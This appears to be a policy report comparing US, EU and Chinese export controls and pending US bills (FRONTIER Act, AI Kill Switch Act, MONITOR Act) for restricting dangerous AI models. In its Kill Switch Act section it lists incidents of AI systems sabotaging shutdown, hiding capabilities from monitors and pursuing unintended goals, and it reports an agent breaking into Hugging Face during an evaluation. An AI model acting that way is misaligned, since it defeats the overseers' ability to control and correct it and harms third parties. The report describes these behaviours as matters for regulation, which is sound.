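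Kessler more or less confirmed this at the hearing. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. When asked how the government would get the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

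Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Defenders had been using these models to find flaws in their own systems, which helps explain their position.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that over the longer term, strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and foreign governments to develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption. But he also thinks that weak controls let dangerous technology leak to rivals, and that no safeguard is a permanent fix.

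### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. Legion is a US company that was building Fable 5 into its software for drafting and managing legal cases. It employs developers who work from Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep the model running for Americans.

Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order. It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Statutory power was especially important because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary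 court review of federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that Commerce acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because no judge decided the case, Commerce can still maintain that remote access to a model is an export, and a future target would have to contest that position from the beginning.

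This outcome was likely because the order lasted only a short time. A company that loses its main product for weeks has good reason to settle, and once Commerce withdraws a letter, there may be nothing left for a court to set aside.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS did issue a rule about remote access in November, but it covered chips. The agency said it wanted to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting computing power in third countries when they could not import it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

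The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Because the restriction applies to supplying the chips, which are plainly exportable goods, BIS could limit remote access without claiming that remote access is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for hosted services but does not, on its face, overturn it.

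The same rule formally removed the control-list entry for AI model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was still in the regulations in June, although Commerce was not enforcing it.

In June, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could set technical parameters for models of concern and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category of the list, so that developers would know what worried the government. As of early December, no such control is known, nor any public guidance on when a model needs a licence. To restrict another model under export law, Commerce would have to write a new entry for the list or send another letter.

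## Whether export-control catch-alls reach biological and cyber models

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied partly on a clause about foreign military intelligence. The United States, the EU and China also have older catch-all clauses aimed at weapons of mass destruction. Like the clause in the letter, these have no computing threshold or test of generality.

### The US clause on biological weapons

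BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires exporters to get a licence for an item if they know that someone will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. RPI, a university in New York State, advises its researchers that gene fragments from a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli* are unlisted if they don't code for the toxin. But it also advises that any item needs a licence or a control plan if the researchers know of a weapons use.

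A biological AI model fits this clause well, since the clause covers design, which is what many of these models do. The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. BIS defines knowledge to include "reason to know", which covers awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. A developer that sent its weights to an institute with a known weapons programme would meet this requirement even if nobody there had mentioned weapons. It probably would not be met if the developer supplied 2,000 ordinary laboratories and knew only that its model could redesign a dangerous virus. The clause depends on what a recipient will do, so an evaluation that proves a dangerous capability does not trigger it.

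BIS can avoid the knowledge problem by sending an is-informed letter under section 744.4(b), if it finds an unacceptable risk of use in weapons or diversion to them. It can give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days. But the wording covers a specific export, or specified items going to "a certain end-user", so it would be a poor basis for a worldwide ban like the one in June. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS must refuse a licence if the export would materially contribute to a weapon.

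Section 744.6 goes further by barring US companies and citizens from providing services that they know may assist biological weapons work. A company that knowingly let a weapons programme use its model online could therefore break the law even if remote use is not an export, the point disputed in June.

Sections 744.2 to 744.4 deal with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, but there is no equivalent clause for cyber weapons. Entry 4D004 of the control list partly fills this gap. It covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. The entry might cover a model designed to write working attacks, but probably not one that only finds flaws.

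### Published software and open weights

Section 744.4 applies only to items "subject to" the export regulations, and published software and technology are not. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. Weights that anyone can download and pass on therefore appear to be outside the regulations, including the clause on biological weapons.

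The exemption covers only what the developer has posted. If a laboratory trains an open protein model further on virus data and keeps the new weights private, those weights are still subject to the regulations. So are weights that a developer shares under terms forbidding redistribution, as Google DeepMind did with its structure-prediction model AlphaFold 3. This gives developers an odd incentive to release a model to everybody, since restricting it to vetted users keeps it under export control.

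BIS could narrow the exemption by changing the rule, as it has done before. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm. The firearms rule is a useful precedent because it defines the files by what they can produce and has no size threshold. A similar rule for models would be harder to write, because a firearm file makes one known object, while a protein model might produce a medicine or a toxin depending on the prompt. Publishers of encryption code and firearm files have challenged export controls in court as restrictions on free speech, and a model developer could do the same.

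It is less clear whether BIS could stop a first release by sending the developer a letter while the weights were still private. BIS could certainly use a letter to stop the developer from sending the weights to a particular foreign laboratory. But the regulations exempt software as soon as it becomes public, so the developer could argue that posting the weights was lawful.

### The withdrawn US control on model weights

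The only US list entry written specifically for model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule's 4E091, would not have covered narrow models. It applied only to closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the largest version of ESM3 used about a ninetieth of that. The entry's removal in November 2026 therefore didn't change the legal position of narrow models.

The closest biological entry still on the list covers software designed for machines that assemble or synthesise DNA. A protein model that only outputs a sequence is a different kind of product, so section 744.4 is more likely to reach it.

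### Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation

Regulation 2021/821 controls EU exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Annex I lists the items that always need an authorisation. The version that took effect in November 2025 has no entry for AI model weights, biological or otherwise, and no later addition is known. The annex does include the same entry for intrusion software as the US list, because both lists implement controls agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

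Article 4, the catch-all clause, covers unlisted items that are or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that could deliver them. If a national authority informs an exporter of such a use, the exporter needs an authorisation. An exporter that is already aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. A member state can extend the duty to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

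"May be intended" is a lower standard than the US requirement to know that someone will use the item in a weapon. Still, the authority needs some link to a use. Evidence that a model can design a dangerous virus would support a warning about a particular buyer, but it is weaker grounds for restricting every export.

Article 4 also covers unlisted items for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, such as Russia. The regulation defines military end use narrowly, mostly as building, testing or maintaining military equipment, so a hacking unit's use of a model to break into networks might not qualify. Article 5, a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance, covers products specially designed to spy on people covertly. A general tool for finding software flaws doesn't fit that description.

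Articles 9 and 10 offer a more direct way to reach a narrow model. Article 9 lets a member state require authorisation to export unlisted items on grounds of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for chipmaking equipment. It could in principle also list the weights of models that pass a specified test of virus design or hacking, which would be a capability trigger. Under Article 10, other member states could then apply that entry to their own exporters, but only after the national authority has informed the exporter that its items may be intended for a use that raises security or human rights concerns. No member state is known to have listed a biological or cyber model in this way.

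The legal status of open weights is slightly less certain in the EU than in the United States. The regulation counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, which seems to include a public upload. The exemptions for material in the public domain are in notes to Annex I, and it is debatable whether they also limit Article 4, which deals with items outside that annex. An authority would also struggle to say what use is "intended" when the developer has no particular recipient in mind.

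### China's draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (*Announcement No. 48*). The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list is known as of early December.

According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), the draft would restrict core technology for a large model if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the world's top ten for capability. Few narrow models would meet either of the first two conditions, but a leading protein model might meet the third if a ranking within one field counts.

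The draft also names techniques, which matters more for narrow models. According to China's commerce ministry (2026), exporters would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, and would be barred from exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. The ministry said that attackers could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that "non-state actors" might get hold of it. These entries are the closest any of the three regimes comes to directly listing a hazardous kind of cyber model.

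The draft would prohibit exports of certain technology for pathogenic microorganisms, but the ministry discusses this under biomedicine and does not mention AI models that design proteins or viruses. A biological model could perhaps be covered because of its training data. Rong reports a ban on exporting large models trained on China's "core data" and restrictions on those trained on "important data", and these categories could include some genetic data.

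The controls would not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry promises automatic licences, approved more or less on filing, for open-sourcing technology that a developer has not yet released. Those licences presumably apply only to restricted technology, because exporters cannot get licences for prohibited technology. The draft would therefore stop a developer from open-sourcing a new malware generator but would not cover one already public.

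Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers, including sales of the technology, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Registration gives officials early information about who wants which technology, but it is not a licence.

China also has a general clause in a separate statute, the Export Control Law of 2020. Article 12 requires a licence for unlisted goods, technologies or services if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that they may endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. This clause is broader than either the US or the EU clause because it covers national security in general. It can therefore apply to a cyber model with no link to a conventional weapons programme.

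### A protein model and a cyber model under all three regimes

Suppose laboratories in Boston, Utrecht and Shanghai each develop the same protein model and publish its weights under a licence that lets anyone copy them. Suppose also that a company in each country keeps the weights of a small cyber model on its own servers and sells subscriptions to foreign customers. The cyber model finds software flaws but does not write attacks.

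| Regime | Open protein model | Cyber model sold by subscription |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside the regulations once posted | No cyber-weapons clause; a military-intelligence letter is possible but legally disputed |
| European Union | Unlisted; Article 4 applies only with a link to a weapons use | Probably unlisted, and Article 4 is a poor fit |
| China | Outside the draft list once public | Draft lists the technique but probably leaves out subscription access; Article 12 could apply |

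Export controls are least likely to cover the protein model in Boston, where the exemption for published software is clearest. In Utrecht, the Dutch authority could write to the laboratory before the release if it had intelligence that a foreign weapons programme was waiting for the model. In Shanghai, the authorities could still try to use Article 12 of the Export Control Law, which has no express exemption for open-source technology.

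For the cyber model, the US company would be most exposed if it knew that a customer was a military intelligence service in one of the countries concerned, because section 744.6 also bars services to those customers. Otherwise, Commerce would have to revive its claim that remote use is an export. The EU's definition of an export refers to making software available electronically, so it arguably supports that claim better than the US rules do. But this is little help to an authority if the model is not listed and Article 4 doesn't cover its use.

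China's commerce ministry, by contrast, would exclude from its draft controls remote access to restricted large models through programming interfaces, websites, apps and hosted software, because the technology stays in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad, although officials had discussed in July limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A 3-billion-parameter cyber model might not count as "large", but the same reasoning would apply to it. If the model also generated malicious code, the company could not safely rely on the exclusion, which the ministry describes only for restricted technology. Article 12 also covers services, so the authorities could use it to stop a particular subscription.

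### What export law leaves out, and the case for using it anyway

All of these laws govern transfers abroad or to foreigners. An American in Ohio could use the cyber model against a hospital in Texas without exporting anything, and a Dutch laboratory could generally send its protein model to anyone in the EU. None of the clauses requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from thieves or report accidents at home. A licence can carry security conditions, but a developer with enough domestic customers can avoid needing one.

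The argument for using these powers is that they are quick and most are already in force. Section 744.4 has been in the US regulations since at least 1996. BIS can act on it by telephone, and an EU authority can inform an exporter without waiting for new legislation. China started its registration scheme on the day it published the draft. An AI statute that covered narrow models properly could take years to pass and would need staff able to test them.

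That argument is strong when a government learns that a developer is about to send closed weights to a suspicious laboratory abroad. Export officials routinely handle cases like this, and the biological weapons clauses give them a firm legal basis to act. The argument is much weaker for open releases, because officials might have to act before anyone had tested the model. It is also much weaker for cyber models outside China, where the general clauses were written for other weapons.

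## The FRONTIER Act and other US rules based on computing power

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a domestic rule, alongside its export controls, that covered some biological AI models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply, to require developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something harmful. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

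The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for reporting, after consulting other departments, and to update them regularly. The two thresholds applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. The order did not limit these conditions to computing power, so Commerce could arguably have added a category for cyber models or a test based on what a model can do.

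However, the order left unclear whether its lower threshold applied to narrow biological models. The reporting duty fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in a wide range of contexts. Few protein models fit that description. But the lower threshold covered "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences, and it would have had almost no effect if those models also had to be broad. The large version of ESM3 exceeded that threshold about tenfold. RFdiffusion learned mainly from protein structures, so it might not have counted as a sequence model at any size.

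In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models but left out the biological one, so the first attempt to update the conditions would have narrowed them. BIS never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, ending the biological threshold. While in force, the order only required reports, and Commerce could not have used it to stop a release.

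### Three state laws with the same threshold

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models. CSIS sees signs of a consensus among such laws on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and none is known to have a lower threshold for biological data.

California officials can only recommend changes to the law's coverage, and no official in New York or Illinois is known to have the power to bring a narrow model under state law by naming it. The 2023 federal order therefore remains the only US rule of this kind with a separate threshold for biology.

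### Which models the FRONTIER Act covers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it. On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. The bill was still pending in committee in September, according to *US HB9925* (2026) on the legislation tracker LegiScan.

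The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The bill's test for a foundation model matches California's, which requires breadth and generality, so a narrow model does not qualify, whatever its size.

The duties then depend on how big the developer is.

| Developer of a frontier model | Size test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
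|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

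These duties apply only to a company's frontier models. A large laboratory with a general-purpose model above the threshold would have to write a risk framework, but the framework would only have to cover its frontier models. If the same laboratory also released a small tool for designing viruses, the bill would impose no duties for that tool.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill defines catastrophic risk to include help with developing biological or cyber weapons, if the help is not publicly available and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. But the definition covers only risks from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a narrow model cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous it is. The same is true of systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

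### A threshold that can only go up

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules. Under section 3(f), this official could raise the computing threshold and the revenue and spending figures by regulation, but could not lower any of them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes this limit and predicts that the office will be underpowered.

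The restriction fits badly with the section's stated purpose. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. Suppose that by 2028 a language model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations can do everything that worried officials about a model trained with 10^26. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only publish a finding that no increase was warranted.

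There is a sensible case for letting officials raise the threshold as cheaper computing brings ordinary models over it. Legislators may also prefer that any extension of the law to new firms require their vote. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which suggests the limit was deliberate. Still, letting officials only raise the threshold is an odd way to pursue a two-sided aim.

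### Emergency orders under section 8

The bill's strongest power, in Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's size. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access, and could depend on whether particular safeguards are in place.

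The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice beforehand, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary may skip this if the danger is too close, but must give the reasons in writing.
2. The developer has 10 days from receiving the order to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
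3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, based on a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If Commerce has published relevant test methods, the Secretary must first apply them to the case.
4. A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that date.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 5, the decision is due by day 35 and the provisional order lapses by day 42, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing decision and while a provisional order is in effect, so if Commerce takes too long, the provisional order lapses and Commerce can no longer replace it.

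At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the first independent check comes in court. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

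Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could go without ordinary court review for up to 45 days. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a case like Anthropic's might well be over before a judge could consider it. But Anthropic would have received a document stating the basis for the order and what it had to do to get the order lifted, and the Secretary would have had to send Congress a copy within three days. Members of Congress complained in June that both the basis and the conditions for lifting the controls were missing.

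Anyone bound by an order who violates it could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A person who violates an order wilfully could be fined up to $1 million per violation and imprisoned for up to 10 years.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who know about the order and act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

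### Small models derived from a suspended model

Section 8 contains one way to reach a small or narrow model. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order against a frontier model also covers any model made by modifying its weights. The bill mentions fine-tuning, pruning (removing parameters) and merging with another model, among other methods. The order also covers models developed after it takes effect and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. These derived models don't have to meet a computing threshold or test of generality themselves.

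Section 8 would not apply to the hypothetical cyber model with 3 billion parameters if a company trained it from scratch on public code, but a suspension order would cover it if the company distilled it from one of its own frontier models after the Secretary suspended the frontier model. This rule is useful because a developer could otherwise comply with an order and still sell a smaller copy with the same dangerous skill.

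The Secretary must first find an imminent catastrophic risk in the parent model, so the power does not cover narrow models without such a parent. The part of the rule about outputs would also not cover a small model distilled before the order. If an unrelated company did the distilling, the order might describe its model without binding the company.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken by another route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Another law could authorise such an action only if it expressly referred to section 8.

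For frontier models, this would probably make another letter like the one of 12 June harder to defend, but it would not rule one out. Lutnick relied on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could cite the same risk without mentioning catastrophe. The clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court would have to look at the government's real reasons.

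The clause bars other powers only for frontier developers and their frontier models. Federal agencies would therefore keep whatever powers they already have over a narrow model outside the definition, including the export catch-alls. A developer would find little support in the text for arguing that Congress meant to leave such models alone when it limited the emergency power to larger ones.

Developers of narrow models would avoid the bill's duties but would also lack its protections. If Commerce feared that a frontier model could help someone make a virus, it could issue an emergency order, but it would have to give reasons, hold a hearing on request and make a new finding every 90 days. It could not issue such an order for a protein model that raised the same fear, but it could still send an is-informed letter about a foreign buyer, with no hearing and no fixed end date.

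### A protein model trained with 10^24 operations

Suppose a US company trains a protein model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens of protein sequence. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^12, or about 10^24 operations, close to the number used to train the large version of ESM3. Government scientists then test the model and conclude that it can redesign a known toxin so that existing antidotes no longer work. The company plans to publish the weights in two weeks.

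The 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, would have required the company to report its training plans and any relevant test results, because the company was ten times over the order's biological threshold. Officials might then have learned of the problem earlier.

The model would fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold by a factor of 100. It would also fail the Act's test of breadth, because the company trained it on one kind of data for one family of tasks. The Secretary could not issue even a provisional order, because section 8 allows one only for a frontier model. Verification organisations could not refer the case to the Secretary as an imminent catastrophic risk either, because they assess only very large frontier developers.

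Officials could still ask the company to wait, and BIS could use the export catch-all against a transfer to a foreign weapons programme. Neither step would stop a determined company from publishing the weights in the United States.

If the company trained a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations, the model would exceed the compute threshold, but the bill still wouldn't cover it because it would be too narrow. If the company combined the protein model with a large language model, the combination could count as a foundation model, and the bill would then apply if the total compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

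### What the July bill would leave to the states

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year limit on the equivalent clause in the June draft, but the July bill has no such limit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls displacing named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review a bold bet.

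This matters for narrow models because the clause refers to "an AI model", not "a frontier model". It could therefore block a state law requiring developers of biological models to report accidents, even though no federal law would impose the same duty. The state would have a better argument on disclosure and auditing, because those parts of the clause depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The state could argue that its law covers something else. A state power to suspend a dangerous protein model might also survive, since suspension falls outside the three areas.

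The July bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as covering the whole industry. If so, they would have protected an employee of a small biology company who reported a hazardous model. The July bill lets members of the public report incidents to the Under Secretary, but only incidents involving frontier models, and it doesn't protect them from being fired for reporting.

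### Trahan's revision and the proposal to allow a lower threshold

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The biggest known change is that the revision, like two competing bills, would not override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A state could then write its own rules for biological or cyber models without the difficulty that the July bill would create.

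The revision would still put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on independent verification organisations and let the government block dangerous models. It would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any new category for narrow models. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version by 4 December, though Trahan said they were still talking. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

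A smaller amendment would let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it. This would align the power with the aim in section 3(f) and would be worthwhile for general-purpose models. If the threshold fell to 10^25, for example, the law would cover about fifteen more models, by CSIS's count.

Lowering the threshold would do little about narrow models, because the Under Secretary still could not change the definition of a foundation model. If the threshold fell to 10^23 operations, a modest language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would become a frontier model, because training it takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Its developer would then have to publish reports on it. The protein model in the example used more compute than this language model but would still be outside the law.

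To reach the protein model, Congress would have to add a separate category without the breadth test, much as the 2023 order did for biological sequences. If it put the category inside the definition of a frontier model, the emergency power and the definition of catastrophic risk would automatically cover it too. A matching category for cyber models would be harder to define by training data. Developers train ordinary coding assistants and flaw-finding tools on much the same code, so a threshold for models trained mainly on code would cover many harmless products.

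## Other US bills that would let the government block a model

The FRONTIER Act is one of several US proposals for blocking a dangerous model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day in July 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Three House members have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, and Senate negotiators were working on another in September.

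None of these bills is law, and most seem to be aimed at frontier models. The Kill Switch Act would also start by covering very expensive models, but it would let an official redefine what it covers.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act defines its targets

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only if the computing power used to develop the AI system costs more than $100 million at the going US cloud price. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

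The bill does not require a model to be general-purpose, so a narrow model could qualify if it was expensive and lucrative enough, as the model behind a large driverless taxi service might be.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars allows more computation. If a cloud company charges $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is fairly close to the 10^26 in the state laws. If the price halved, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would no longer cover models trained with amounts between those two figures. At the original price, training the hypothetical cyber model with 3 billion parameters would cost about $50,000, or 1/2,000 of the threshold.

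The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary could raise or lower the figures, while the official in the July FRONTIER Act could only raise them. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities, how its developer makes the weights available, and the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear fields.

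It is less certain that the Secretary could drop the cost test and cover a category such as any commercial model that designs viruses well. The bill refers to updating the definitions, which suggests modest changes. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the telecommunications regulator's power to "modify" a requirement did not let it make a fundamental change, and a company could make a similar argument here. But the list of factors supports a broader reading, because a Secretary who could only adjust two dollar figures would have little reason to study biological capabilities or the release of weights.

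Even on the broader reading, the Secretary would be amending a definition for a whole class of models. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first, so this would be a slow way to deal with one model that was about to go online. The bill also exempts entities that offer their technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so the Secretary could not bring them under it.

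### Shutdown orders after an incident

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
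- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Most of this list concerns AI agents that act on their own. A model that outputs protein sequences does not resist shutdown or pursue goals, so in practice only the second kind could apply to it, and only after people had died. It is also debatable whether the second kind includes deliberate misuse. If a criminal used the model to design a virus, the software would have worked as intended, but the developer would not have intended the result.

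Test results cannot trigger an order, since the incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Secretary could not change this by rule, because the bill lets them update only the definitions of the technology and the entity.

The exclusion of testing may rule out the case most often linked to the bill. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers neither incidents in testing nor systems that nobody outside the company can use, and OpenAI had not released the model. Homeland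 Security could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agent was inside someone else's computers, but the bill would still not cover an unreleased model. The published text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, which may explain why it fits the incident poorly.

After an incident, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and could then order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would get no hearing beforehand. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't reply within five days. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date, so an order could last indefinitely unless the Secretary or the court ended it. Defying an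 order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Supporters say reliable controls will make people more willing to use AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The article also notes the Trump administration's general view that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive.

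TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a more specific worry about what happens to businesses that depend on a model when the government switches it off. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The bill partly addresses the problem by having the Secretary consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and by making the company notify users of an order as far as practicable. But a notice that arrives after the service has stopped would be little help to a hospital that was using it.

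In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will be in a better position to try again, because Democrats take control of the House then and have elected him chair of their House caucus, their fourth-ranking post. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

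### Approval and safety standards before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, even if nobody has found a danger. Most of the other proposals would allow a release unless an official finds a reason to stop it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the Act, independent verification organisations would do the testing, not the government.

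Under licensing, the definition of which models are covered is especially important, because a model outside it needs no approval. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues do not mention a separate category for narrow models.

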